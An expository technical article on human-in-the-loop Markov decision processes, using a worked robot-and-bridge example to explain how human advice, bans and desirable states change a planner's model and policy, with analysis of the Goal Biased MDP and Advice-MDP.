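# Human-in-the-loop Markov decision processes for helping an agent without full retraining

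## The shared decision model and the ways a human can help

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which an agent, such as a robot, chooses a series of actions without being certain what each will lead to. It describes the task as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, from which a computer can work out how the agent should behave. In a human-in-the-loop version, a human supervisor watches the agent work on the task and can either advise it or take over the controls to get it past a difficulty quickly. Robots run into conditions their designers did not foresee, such as ice or roadworks, and a person who sees the problem can often supply the missing fact in seconds. Recomputing the robot's behaviour or retraining it may take hours and new data.

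The supervisor's time is scarce, and one person may have many robots to look after. Researchers studying these models therefore weigh the improvement in the agent's performance against the human attention it requires, and examine how much of the agent's existing behaviour has to change.

### States, actions and values

Take a robot that must reach a goal on the far side of a river. From its starting cell, S, it can step onto a bridge cell, which costs 1 point. From there it either reaches the goal, for 100 points, or gets stuck, for −50. It can also take a detour of six steps, at 1 point each, which always ends at the goal and the same 100 points. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

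In an MDP, the robot's possible positions are the states and its moves are the actions. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the average reward for that step. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the robot's chance of crossing the bridge doesn't depend on how it got there. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

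The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole trip. Many models multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favours policies that finish early. The bridge problem uses no discounting (γ = 1) because every trip is short and each step of the detour already subtracts a point.

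Two quantities summarise how good a policy is. The state value V(s) is the total reward expected from state s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the total expected from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. For the best policy, V(s) is simply the largest Q(s, a) available in s.

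Suppose the robot's model gives a crossing a success rate of 0.98. The expected return from the bridge cell is then 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 50 = 97 points. Stepping onto the bridge has a reward of −1, so its Q-value is 96. The detour's Q-value is 100 − 6 = 94, so the best policy takes the bridge, which is better by two points. The first step of each route has the same immediate reward, −1, and the routes differ only in their values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among the practical pitfalls of the basic methods.

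### Planning from a model and learning by trial and error

That calculation relied entirely on the model. Computing a policy from transition probabilities and rewards that are known in advance is called planning. The standard method, value iteration, starts every state at a value of zero and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all of them. In the bridge problem, the first sweep gives the bridge cell a value of 97 and the last cell of the detour a value of 99. The second sweep carries the bridge's value back to S, giving S a value of 96. The detour's value moves back one cell per sweep and reaches S on the sixth sweep as 94, which is too low to change the choice. The values no longer change after that.

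Reinforcement learning is for an agent that lacks such a model. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the wider problem as learning to act well in an unknown environment from the data that the agent's own actions generate. The agent learns nothing about options it never tries. To learn this way that a bridge is dangerous, a robot would have to get stuck on it, perhaps several times, losing 50 points each time.

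Some algorithms fall on the border between planning and learning. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) sorts algorithms by whether they can query a model from any state and whether they store a solution that covers all states. Value iteration and model-based reinforcement learning do both, which places them on the border.

The most important factor in how a human can help is whether the agent has a model. If a human reports that a bridge is slippery, a planner can use that fact to change the transition probability for that bridge. A policy learned by trial and error without a model has no transition probability to change, so the human has to supply the knowledge in another form, as a substitute action or as further training data.

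### One task, two sets of abilities

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2010) includes a human supervisor by defining two MDPs, one for the machine and one for the human. The model is "shared" in that both MDPs have the same states, which describe the situation, and the same rewards, which measure success. This is because the human and the machine work in the same environment towards the same goal, as a surgeon and a robot would when operating on one patient. The actions and transition probabilities differ because the human and the machine have different abilities.

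*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) builds on the same division and illustrates it with a robot arm that moves objects from a table into a box. The arm succeeds with 85% of small objects and 50% of large ones under automatic control, and with 95% and 75% when a human operates it remotely. The gain from human control is much bigger for large objects. If the arm gets one attempt at one object of each kind, it places both 42.5% of the time under automatic control and about 71% of the time under human control. If the human handles only the large object, the arm places both about 64% of the time, achieving roughly three quarters of the improvement with half of the human's work.

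In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) notes that besides skill, a person can offer a better view of the current state and can take actions the machine cannot, such as climbing stairs. He distinguishes systems whose plans include possible human actions from systems whose plans do not. A robot vacuum cleaner's model may not include its owner carrying it to another floor, so its plan can never include asking for this help.

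A shared reward function does not specify how to account for the human's effort. Mouaddib and colleagues subtract a penalty for the human's attention from the task reward, which puts the person's time and the robot's reward on a single scale. Fu and Topcu keep effort as a separate objective. They compute policies in which neither effort nor task performance can improve without the other getting worse, and let the user set the weights. Subtraction gives a single answer, but the quality of that answer depends on how someone chooses to convert minutes into reward.

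### Snow on the bridge

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) describes a snow-covered bridge that a robot can cross only if a human teleoperates it, or drives it by remote control. Suppose the bridge in the earlier example has the same snow on it, and only the human knows. The robot's real success rate drops to 0.70, and the real value of crossing drops to 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 50 − 1 = 54.

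The robot's model still has 0.98 and 96, so the robot heads for the bridge and does 40 points worse, on average, than it would have on the detour. Because its model predicts a very good result, nothing would trigger a request for help, and someone has to volunteer the information.

A human who drives the robot across the snowy bridge succeeds with probability 0.97. This option is worth 94.5 points minus c, the penalty for using the driver's attention.

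| Option at S | Success rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous crossing, according to the robot's model | 0.98 | 96 |
| Six-step detour | 1.00 | 94 |
| Autonomous crossing in snow | 0.70 | 54 |
| Human-driven crossing in snow | 0.97 | 94.5 − c |

If the detour is open, teleoperation is better only when c is below 0.5. If the detour is closed, the alternative is the autonomous crossing at 54, and teleoperation is better whenever c is below 40.5.

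The value of the human's knowledge and skill depends on whether the detour is open. While it is open, telling the robot about the snow gains 40 points, and good driving can add at most another half point. Once the detour closes, the robot has only one way to go, so the knowledge alone gains nothing and all 40.5 points come from the driving.

The robot's original choice was also sensitive to small errors in its model. The bridge is better than the detour only if its success rate is above about 0.967, so overstating that rate by 1.5 percentage points can lead the robot to pick the wrong route.

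### Autonomy, recommendation and teleoperation

A human can help an agent by recommending states or actions, which the agent works into its own decision and carries out itself. This falls between full autonomy and teleoperation. In *Integrating the Human Recommendations in the Decision Process of Autonomous Agents*, Côté, Bouzid and Mouaddib (2011) compare the three modes by how well the agent performs and how much human time it needs. They rate performance as poor under full autonomy, which takes no human time, good with recommendations, which take some, and very good under teleoperation, which takes the human's full attention. They favor recommendations largely because a person who only has to advise can supervise more robots.

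The snow example fits this ranking. Full autonomy yields 54, teleoperation yields 94.5 − c, and a recommendation to avoid the bridge yields 94 minus the effort of giving it. If advising takes a few seconds and driving takes minutes, advice is the better choice as long as there is another route to recommend.

But the ranking is a set of verbal ratings, and it assumes that a human at the controls does better than the machine. Measurements with a robot arm show how that can fail. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, without retraining it. Thirteen people, watching through a webcam, used a gamepad to help a real arm stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The policy succeeded in 8.3% of trials on its own, and people controlling the arm the whole time succeeded in 34.5%. When they could take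 over and hand back control at will, success rose to 77.4%, with the human in control for 44% of the time. The order was the same in simulation (8.3%, 44.0% and 65.5%), but the advantage of takeovers over constant teleoperation was not statistically significant there.

This experiment tested takeovers rather than recommendations, so it leaves the middle row of the 2011 ranking untested. It does count against the idea that more human control is always better. In the shared MDP, the human's transition probabilities are better than the agent's in some states and worse in others, so a mixture of the two can outperform either one alone. In the bridge example, if the human drives no better on dry ground than in snow, taking over on a dry bridge would lose 1.5 points plus c.

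Waymo's robotaxis, which have no remote drivers, give an idea of what recommendation looks like at scale. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer specific requests from a car, and the car's driving system can use or reject their suggestions. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which is more cars than one person could drive remotely at once.

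It is harder to establish how much human attention the cars take. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven declined to answer. Most of the companies limit these staff to giving guidance, but Tesla also lets them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

The Senate report also describes a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out, even though the system was free to reject the information. Recommendations pass on the human's errors as well as the human's knowledge, and some errors do more harm than others. A false warning about a dry bridge would make the robot lose 2 points, while a false all-clear would make it lose 40 if its model had correctly included the snow.

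### Four degrees of change

Forms of human help differ widely in how much they change the agent. The lightest form replaces one action and leaves the model and policy unchanged. For example, the human orders the detour or drives the robot across the bridge. For a single trip, this works as well as a deeper change. But on the next snowy morning, the robot's model still assigns 96 to the bridge, so the human has to step in again.

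A deeper change corrects the model and recomputes part of the policy. When the crossing rate is corrected from 0.98 to 0.70, the value of the bridge cell falls from 97 to 55, and the choice at S switches to the detour. The five cells along the detour keep their values because the best route from them does not cross the bridge, so only two of the seven cells where the robot makes a decision need to be recomputed.

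Updating only the affected states can save considerable time in a large problem. When Côté and colleagues forbade one state in the middle of a map of 200,000 states, updating the states that their method picked out as affected took 16 seconds, while value iteration over the whole map took more than three and a half minutes. With 1.7 million states, the partial update took less than four minutes and the full one took two hours.

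Recomputing the whole policy is the safe choice when nobody can tell which states a correction affects. It requires the corrected model and computing time but no new experience, and a problem as small as the bridge takes very little time to recompute.

The remaining option is to continue training. *MILE* (2025), a method for robots without access to the transition probabilities or the reward function, starts from an existing policy and lets a human take over at any moment. It records what the robot and the human do at each step and, after each round of trials, trains the policy further on all the data collected so far. No one has to write down a model, but the effect of training is hard to confine to particular states because a neural network uses the same parameters for many of them. Training on what happened at a snowy bridge can also change what the robot does at a dry one.

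If full retraining means producing the whole policy again, then replacing an action and recomputing part of a policy both avoid it. Recomputing the whole policy counts as full retraining, even though a planner needs no new data to do it, and the partial methods exist to avoid that computation. Continued training is a borderline case. It starts from the old policy rather than from scratch, but it can change the agent's behaviour in any state, and it needs human interventions to learn from.

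Much of the work on planning comes from the University of Caen. The Mixed MDP (2010), developed with colleagues in Paris and Massachusetts, plans when to hand control to the supervisor, and the Goal Biased MDP (2011) takes advice about states to seek or avoid. *Humans-Robots Sliding Collaboration Control in Complex Environments with Adjustable Autonomy* (Côté, Canu and colleagues, 2012) presents the Human Help Provider MDP, which distributes requests from several robots among several people. *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising* (Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2019) introduced the Advice-MDP, in which an operator's advice extends the robot's planning model so that the robot can continue without further help. The same three authors studied the timing of requests for support in 2021. The 2026 framework of Shekhar and colleagues includes the human's engagement and the question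 of who holds the initiative in the planning problem, which still reduces to a standard MDP that value iteration can solve.

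## How a recommendation changes the agent's model and policy

A planner cannot use the sentence "there is snow on the bridge" until someone translates it into a change in transition probabilities or rewards. Côté and colleagues at Caen worked on this translation from 2011 to 2013, first with the Goal Biased MDP, in which a supervisor volunteers advice to a single robot, and then with the Human Help Provider MDP (HHP-MDP), in which several robots ask several people for help. Côté's doctoral thesis at Caen, *Raisonnement et décision mixte pour l'autonomie ajustable et le partage d'autorité* (2013), is on the same subject.

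### From a request for help to a changed model

In the HHP-MDP that Côté and colleagues presented in 2012, robots know only part of their environment and occasionally meet a situation that makes their plan useless. When a robot detects such a difficulty, it sends one of several types of request to a controller that serves all the robots. The controller assigns each request to a person, using what it has learned about people's abilities. It also tries to limit the "cost of bother", which Zilberstein defines as how often, or for how long, a system asks for human help.

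In the snowy bridge example, a driver who gets the robot across with probability 0.97 is worth 94.5 points, and one who succeeds with probability 0.90 is worth 84, before any penalty for using the driver's attention. A controller that subtracts this penalty should call the weaker driver only if that person's penalty is more than 10.5 points lower. If the robot only needs to know whether there is snow, driving skill is irrelevant and the controller can ask whoever is least busy.

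Detecting the difficulty is harder, because a robot whose model predicts an easy crossing has no reason to ask anyone. It can start to doubt its model when something happens that is unlikely under that model. Getting stuck has a probability of 2% in the model and 30% in the snow, so a stuck robot has good reason for doubt, but by then it has lost the 50 points. Vanhée and colleagues, from the same Caen group, later criticised this family of models for requiring the system to judge when human support is worth requesting, which can be difficult.

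After a person gives advice, the agent has to incorporate it into its plan. *Integrating Human Recommendations in the Decision Process of Autonomous Agents* (Côté, Bouzid and Mouaddib, 2013) first translates the recommendation into a partial policy, which prescribes actions in only some states, and then translates the partial policy into transition and reward functions for the agent's MDP. The agent can then plan as before.

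A partial policy resembles how people give directions. "At the river, take the detour" specifies what to do at S and leaves the rest to the robot. One way to write such an instruction into an MDP is to change the transitions so that every action at S leads to the first cell of the detour. The robot then has to enter the detour, and the value of S is 94.

The other way is to give the robot a bonus, b, for choosing the detour at S. It takes the detour if 94 + b is more than 96, so b must be above 2. But if the robot can turn around, it can step onto the detour, return to S and collect the bonus again. Each round trip loses 2 points, so any bonus large enough to change the route also rewards the robot for walking back and forth forever. The same problem arises below when a human marks a state as desirable.

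The Goal Biased MDP gives the full mathematics of the translation, for advice about states rather than actions. It is closely related to the 2012 model. Côté and colleagues ended their 2011 paper with a plan to treat recommendations as a partly defined policy for the agent to complete, and Zilberstein describes the advice in the 2012 model as a form of goal bias. The term comes from earlier robotics, including a robot that did no reasoning of its own and followed a person's waypoints through a maze. The robot in the Goal Biased MDP has a policy and computes how the advice should change it.

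The human can mark a state as undesirable, which means the agent should never enter it, or as desirable, which means the agent should pass through it on the way to its goal. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the top of a staircase is undesirable and a dirty patch of floor is desirable. Côté and colleagues call avoiding an undesirable state a strong constraint and visiting a desirable state a weak one, which the agent may fail to follow.

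### Forbidding a state

To forbid a state f, Côté and colleagues add an artificial state, w, and redirect to it every transition that used to lead to f. If T̂ is the new transition function, then for every state s and action a:

T̂(s, a, f) = 0

T̂(s, a, w) = T(s, a, f)

T̂(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) for every other state s′

The state w is absorbing, which means every action there leads back to w. All its rewards are 0, so its value is 0. If the real robot ends up in the forbidden state, because an action went wrong or there was no way to avoid it, it stops and asks the human to teleoperate it.

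In the bridge example, f is the bridge cell. Stepping onto it still gives a reward of −1 but now leads to w, so the Q-value of the bridge at S drops from 96 to −1. The detour's Q-value is still 94, so the robot takes the detour.

The supervisor did not have to estimate the success rate in snow, which is a practical advantage over correcting the model. But the robot learns less from the ban. If the detour closes, a robot with the corrected rate of 0.70 can calculate that crossing alone is worth 54 points. With only the ban, it has to call for a driver, even when the penalty for using the driver's attention exceeds the 40.5 points that good driving would gain.

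The value of 0 also doesn't reflect what happens after the call. A driver who takes over on the bridge succeeds with probability 0.97, so the position is worth 95.5 points minus a penalty for using the driver's attention. Setting the value to 0 is equivalent to making this penalty 95.5 points. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to avoid needing help, but it cannot weigh a call with a small penalty against a long detour, as it could in a model with planned transfers of control. In Zilberstein's terms, a dead end is a state from which the system cannot reach its goal even with human intervention, and any other state is live. The planner treats w as a dead end, although the real robot is usually in a live state there.

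The ban also does not guarantee that the robot stays off the bridge, because what Côté and colleagues call a strong constraint works mathematically as a large penalty. Suppose a riverside path takes four steps and has a 1% chance of ending with the robot sliding onto the bridge. Before the ban, this path was worth 95.97, slightly less than the bridge. After the ban, it is worth 0.99 × 100 − 4 = 95, which is more than the detour. The robot therefore takes the path, and would do so at any risk of sliding up to 2%.

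### Finding the affected states

A ban changes the best action in some states and not in others. To find the states that might need a new action, Côté and colleagues use the policy graph, in which an arrow runs from one state to another if the agent's current best action in the first can lead to the second. They search this graph backwards from f:

1. Put f on a list of states to examine.
2. Take a state off the list and find its parents, the states whose own best action can lead to it.
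3. Add every parent that is not yet in the set U to U, and put it on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

At the end, U contains every state from which the current policy has some chance of reaching f. Value iteration then runs only on U, with the values of all other states held fixed.

The third step of the published pseudocode has a misprint. It puts f, the state just taken off the list, back on the list instead of adding f's parent, so a program that followed it literally would never finish. The formula for parents has a similar error, using the best action of the later state instead of the best action of the parent.

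In the original bridge example, without the riverside path, S is the only parent of the bridge cell, so U contains just S and the update is a single comparison of −1 with 94. If the robot starts from a depot three cells before S, U also includes those three cells, because they lead to the bridge, but not the five detour cells.

U tends to be larger when f is close to the goal, since more routes pass through f. The size of U also depends on how the robot's actions fail. If a failed move leaves the robot where it was, the graph still consists of fairly narrow routes. If a failed move can push the robot in any direction, the robot has a tiny chance of drifting into f from almost anywhere, so almost every state belongs to U. Ignoring very unlikely transitions would keep U small, but the guarantee described next would no longer be exact.

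### Why the other states can keep their policy

Côté and colleagues prove that the old policy is still optimal in every state outside U, because it earns as much there as it did before the ban and no policy can now earn more.

The limit on what a policy can earn comes from comparing the two models. Let V and Q be the best values in the old model and V̂ and Q̂ the best values in the new one. The only difference between the models is that some transitions that led to f now lead to w. If V(f) is at least 0, each of these changes replaces a value with one that is no higher. The paper makes the argument by induction on the number of steps left, i. With no further steps to take, both models give the same immediate reward. If the new values are no higher than the old ones with i steps left, then with one more step:

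Q̂ᵢ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V̂ᵢ(s′), summed over every s′ except f

≤ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Vᵢ(s′), summed over every s′

= Qᵢ₊₁(s, a)

The state w drops out of the first sum because its value is 0. So a ban can never raise a state's value, provided the forbidden state's value was at least 0 before the ban.

For the other half of the proof, suppose the robot follows the old policy from a state s outside U. It never reaches f, and it never enters U, since any state that leads into U also leads to f and so is itself in U. The robot therefore meets only transitions that the ban left unchanged, and it still earns V(s). No policy can earn more than V(s) from s in the new model, so the old policy is still optimal.

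This second half is Lemma 2 in the paper. The printed version refers to states inside U, but it has to be about states outside U, because S is in U and the Q-value of its old action falls from 96 to −1.

The published reasoning for the first half, Lemma 1, also has a gap. It relies on a state outside U having no chance of reaching f, which is true under the state's best action, but the lemma covers every action. A robot next to the bridge can step onto it even if its policy would never do so. The inequality still holds for such actions because rewards are assumed never to be negative, so V(f) is at least 0.

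The bridge example has negative rewards, since the agent loses one point for each step and 50 for getting stuck. The theorem still applies because the bridge cell has a value of 97. The proof works whenever the value of w is no higher than the value of the state it replaces.

The backward search works only for bad news, because good news about a place can change the best action in states from which the current policy never reaches it. For example, once the robot has switched to the detour, no state has a best action that leads to the bridge. If the snow melts and the supervisor lifts the ban, a search backwards from the bridge finds no parents, so U is empty and the robot keeps taking the detour and loses 2 points per trip. To undo a ban, the robot needs either a stored copy of its earlier values and policy or a wider recomputation.

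### When every step has a cost

The assumption of non-negative rewards rules out a common kind of problem, although Côté and colleagues introduce it as made "without loss of generality", meaning that it rules out no cases that matter. Suppose that the robot gets a reward of 0 instead of 100 for reaching the goal, and a reward of −1 for every step. Many route-planning problems have this form because the aim is to arrive in as few steps as possible.

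The detour is now worth −6. Stepping onto the bridge that the supervisor has just forbidden loses 1 point and leads to w. Every step loses points, but nothing more can happen in w, so w is worth 0, as much as the goal. Stepping onto the bridge is therefore worth −1 in total, so the planner sends the robot onto it instead of the detour.

The ban can even make the bridge more attractive. If the model still includes the 50-point loss for getting stuck, the ban raises the value of crossing from −1 − 0.02 × 50 = −2 to −1.

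The theorem fails in this setting too. Suppose the robot already knows about the snow. Crossing the bridge is then worth −1 − 0.30 × 50 = −16, so its policy takes the detour. If the supervisor forbids the bridge anyway, no state's policy leads there, so U is empty and the robot stays on the detour. Under the new model, crossing is worth −1, so a full recomputation would send the robot onto the bridge. The partial update keeps the robot off the bridge, as intended, only because it misses the best policy for the new model.

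Adding a constant to every reward to make them all positive does not solve the problem. If the constant is 2, the reward for each step changes from −1 to 1, and the robot does best by never arriving. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant to all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but the constant has to be added at w as well, and then the value of w is no longer 0.

The effect of w depends on how it compares with the alternatives. In this example, any value below −5 makes the robot take the detour. A designer can set w lower than any value the robot could get elsewhere, and the proof then holds whatever the sign of the rewards.

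In *When a Robot Reaches Out for Human Help*, Andrés, De Barros and colleagues (2018) study tasks in which the robot minimises its cost on the way to a goal and every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, a state the robot cannot get out of alone. They add human actions to the model so that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal, with help if necessary. They compare minimising the probability of using human help with minimising the total expected cost, which includes a finite penalty the first time the robot uses help. They prove that the two objectives are equivalent if the penalty is large enough.

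How large the penalty must be depends on the risks the robot can take. If entering the forbidden bridge incurs the penalty for help, the six-step detour is better than the bridge only if the penalty is above 5 points. On the riverside path, the robot has a 1% chance of sliding onto the bridge, so it loses an average of 4 points plus 1% of the penalty. The detour is better than this path only if the penalty is above 200 points. If the chance of sliding were 0.1%, the penalty would have to be above 2,000 points.

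### Marking a state as desirable

For a desirable state d, Côté and colleagues change the rewards and leave the transitions alone. Every action taken in d now earns the goal's reward:

R_c(d, a) = R(goal, a) for every action a

In the version of the example where the goal gives a reward of 100, suppose the supervisor wants the robot to pass through the third cell of the detour, perhaps to photograph the river. The five cells of the detour have values of 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99. The recommendation changes the reward for acting in the third cell from −1 to 100, so the cell's value rises from 97 to 100 + 98 = 198. The cell is three steps from S, so the detour now has a value of 195 at S, compared with 96 for the bridge, and the robot switches to the detour.

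The update applies to states that can reach d and had a lower value than d before the recommendation, which here are S and the first two cells of the detour. Côté and colleagues leave out states with a higher value, reasoning that they are closer to the goal, so the agent has no reason to go back to d.

Under the new rewards, the agent can gain by going back. A robot in the fourth cell could return to the third, losing 1 point, and collect another 100. It could also stay in the third cell, since "stay" is one of the five actions in the experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever yields a discounted total of 100 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,000 points, while collecting the reward once and going on to the goal yields less than 200. Value iteration over all the states would therefore keep the robot in the third cell.

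Côté and colleagues prevent this by keeping d out of U, so the robot keeps its old action there and continues towards the goal. The states beyond d also keep their old actions, so the robot does not turn around. To attract the robot to d, the value of d must rise once by the new reward and then stay fixed.

The resulting policy is more useful because it is not optimal for the new reward function. Because of the Markov property, the model can use only the current state, which records where the robot is but not whether it has already visited d, so it cannot limit the reward to the first visit. Adding a "visited" marker to the state would fix this properly, but it would double the number of states for each desirable place, so ten places would multiply it by 1,024.

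The rule for choosing U can make the robot ignore a recommendation. Suppose the supervisor marks the first cell of the detour, which has a value of 95. S has a value of 96, so it does not qualify for an update, and the robot still crosses the bridge. Under this rule, a recommendation can only draw the robot to places that already had a higher value than its current position. A vacuum cleaner would ignore a dirty patch behind it, although the paper uses dirty ground as an example of somewhere the robot must go.

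The paper's text describes another filter, which its formal conditions and pseudocode leave out. It skips states worth less than the agent's current state because the agent will not visit them. In the photography example, the filter would exclude the first detour cell from the update, so the cell's value would stay at 95. The detour would still look worth 94 from S, and the robot would take the bridge. The filter therefore removes states the robot has to pass through when advised to take a less direct route.

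If a supervisor forbids several states, U is the union of the sets for each state, regardless of the order of the bans. At worst, the bans block every route and the robot has to call for help.

Handling several desirable states is harder. Côté and colleagues process them in the order in which the human gave them, and later recommendations cannot change a state that an earlier one has updated. Suppose a supervisor marks both the bridge cell and the third detour cell as desirable, and the robot can move in both directions along the detour. Each recommendation on its own would update S and the first two detour cells. If the bridge comes first, the robot heads for the bridge from all three states, and the second recommendation has nothing left to change. In the opposite order, the robot takes the detour, even if the supervisor did not mean the order to matter.

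The paper acknowledges that contradictory advice, such as two recommendations that lead in opposite directions, can produce a bad policy. It also reports that the solution is sometimes poor when there are several desirable states, because the whole policy would need recomputing. For the 2012 version of the HHP-MDP, Côté and colleagues describe ways to limit inconsistencies between a person's recommendations and the agent's plans.

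### How much computation the partial update saves

Côté and colleagues tested the 2011 model on simulated grids in which an agent moves towards a goal and its actions occasionally go wrong. Some walls are hard for the agent to perceive, so a human can provide information it may miss.

In one example, forbidding a state put 21 states in U, and all but three of them needed a different action, so the search included few states unnecessarily. In about 90% of cases, forbidding a state affected fewer than 60 states. The exceptions were mostly near the goal. Desirable states affected fewer states on average than undesirable ones.

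In the paper's worst-case calculation, with 100 states, five actions and 100 iterations, value iteration over the whole grid takes 5,000,000 elementary update operations. The partial update takes 1,371,500 for one forbidden state, 2,027,800 for two and 2,704,100 for three, so the saving falls from 73% to 59% and then to 46%. Each additional forbidden state therefore reduces the saving by about 13 percentage points in this calculation, although the paper describes the number of recommendations as less important than their distance from the goal.

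The savings are greater on large maps:

| States in the map | Partial update | Value iteration over all states | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 second | 9 seconds | 9 times |
| 200,000 | 16 seconds | over 3.5 minutes | over 13 times |
| 1.7 million | under 4 minutes | 2 hours | over 30 times |

For the map of 40,000 states, the paper reports that the partial update covered 8,460 states, or 21% of the map, in 54 iterations, while the full update covered all the states in 465 iterations. The partial update therefore made roughly 40 times fewer state updates in total, but its running time was only nine times shorter.

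Most of the reduction in work therefore came from needing fewer iterations. Côté and colleagues attribute this to the order of the updates, because their method starts with the states most connected to others in U. Order can matter a lot. In the bridge example, value iteration took six sweeps to carry the detour's value back to S, but updating the cells one at a time, backwards from the goal, would take only one. A planner could use a good order without restricting itself to U. The comparison changes both the order and the set of states, so it does not show how much of the speed-up depends on finding U.

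Later work suggests that the absolute times matter less. In 2019, Vanhée and colleagues reported a robot system that took in an operator's advice and planned a new route over a grid of 160,000 tiles within two seconds, without looking for an affected subset. Their planner assumed that moves never fail, which makes the problem easier, and it ran on newer hardware. For a map of that size, a full recomputation can be fast enough for an operator waiting for the robot to react.

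The 2011 experiments measured computation, and they show that a robot can incorporate a ban quickly. They did not measure how long a person takes to notice a hazard and mark it on a map, how often people mark the wrong place, or how many robots one person could advise this way.

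## Ranking several kinds of advice, and a test on robots

A supervisor needs a way to tell a robot which hazards matter more, since one patch of ground may wreck it while another only slows it down. The Goal Biased MDP handles bans and wishes by separate mechanisms and does not rank them. Vanhée and colleagues' Advice-MDP ranks several kinds of advice by importance. They also ran the model on a real robot and timed the people who advised it, which was not done in the 2011 experiments.

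### Five kinds of advice

In an Advice-MDP, the operator's marks replace the reward function. An operator can mark:

- goal states, which the robot should reach
- forbidden states, such as an unidentified puddle, which it should enter only if there is no other way to the goal
- desired states, such as firm ground out of an enemy's sight
- undesired states, such as sand that slows the robot down
- forbidden actions, such as switching on a visible sensor in a certain place.

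Whether to mark something as undesired or forbidden can depend on the mission. For example, acid that will destroy the robot only after the mission should be marked as forbidden if someone will need the robot again, and as undesired otherwise.

The robot must never take a forbidden action. Within that limit, it looks for the best balance between reaching goals and avoiding forbidden states. Desired and undesired states count only when the options are equally good on goals and forbidden states.

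The agent therefore enters a forbidden state only as a last resort, and it can never take a forbidden action. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) defines forbidden states more strictly, for software agents that could reschedule people's meetings. A plan must have zero probability of reaching a forbidden state, so any action that might lead to one is also forbidden. A state that leaves the agent no permitted action becomes forbidden too. If a robot's moves can push it in any direction, forbidding one puddle could make most of the map forbidden.

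### The trouble with a single scale

Suppose a designer turns the marks into ordinary rewards, with 3 points for a desired cell and −1 for an undesired one. Crossing three undesired cells to reach one desired cell then gives a total of 0, and crossing two gives a total of 1. The operator marked some sand and some firm ground but never agreed to that trade-off. Any choice of rewards sets a trade-off of this kind, though different numbers can change how many undesired cells one desired cell offsets.

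The same thing happens with bans. Say the operator forbids the snowy bridge and marks the five cells of the detour as undesired because they are sandy. If the penalty is 4 points for a forbidden cell and 1 for an undesired one, the robot loses 4 points on the bridge and 5 on the detour, so it takes the forbidden bridge. Any penalty above 5 for forbidden cells would prevent that on this map, but a detour with fifty sandy cells would require a penalty above 50.

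Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a general condition under which a single number cannot represent preferences. The condition holds when an outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe result. Such preferences need at least two numbers, compared in order, with the second used only to break ties in the first. On one map with finitely many policies, a large enough penalty can still reproduce the strict ranking from a given starting point, but the designer can't choose one penalty that works for all maps.

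If the ranking changes from place to place, there may be no single set of weights that gives the right behaviour, even on one map. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) proves this with a four-state example, in which the first objective needs a weight of 1/3 in two of the states and 2/3 in the other two. The Advice-MDP uses the same ranking everywhere, so it avoids this problem but cannot express rankings that change from place to place.

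A single scale also counts every crossing equally, although some harms grow faster than the number of crossings. Vanhée and colleagues give the example of a robot losing three wheels instead of one. An ordinary MDP can represent this only by adding a counter to the state, which multiplies the number of states, as a "visited" marker does. The Advice-MDP also adds up crossings, so it would need a different comparison rule to make the third wheel count for more than the first.

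### From marks to a route

The algorithm first deletes forbidden actions from the transition function. It then works backwards, as value iteration does, but keeps four counts for each state instead of one value. If a state's counts are (2, 0, 5, −7), the robot is expected to reach two goals, no forbidden states, five desired states and seven undesired ones from there.

For each action a and each count c, it calculates a regret:

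regret_c(a) = (best_c − value_c(a)) / (highest_c − lowest_c)

Here best_c is what the robot could achieve if it optimized only for c, and value_c(a) is what it gets by taking action a and then following the current policy. The denominator is the difference between the best and worst available actions, which puts all four regrets on a comparable scale. If every action gives the same count, the regret is zero.

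The algorithm adds the regrets for goals and forbidden states into one total, and those for desired and undesired states into another. It picks the action with the lowest total for goals and forbidden states, and uses the other total only to break ties.

With the forbidden bridge and the sandy detour, and moves that never fail, the comparison at S looks like this:

| | Bridge | Detour |
|---|---|---|
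| Goals reached | 1 | 1 |
| Forbidden states entered | 1 | 0 |
| Desired states entered | 0 | 0 |
| Undesired states entered | 0 | 5 |
| Regret for goals and forbidden states | 1 | 0 |
| Regret for desired and undesired states | 0 | 1 |

The robot takes the detour, and would still take it if it had 500 sandy cells.

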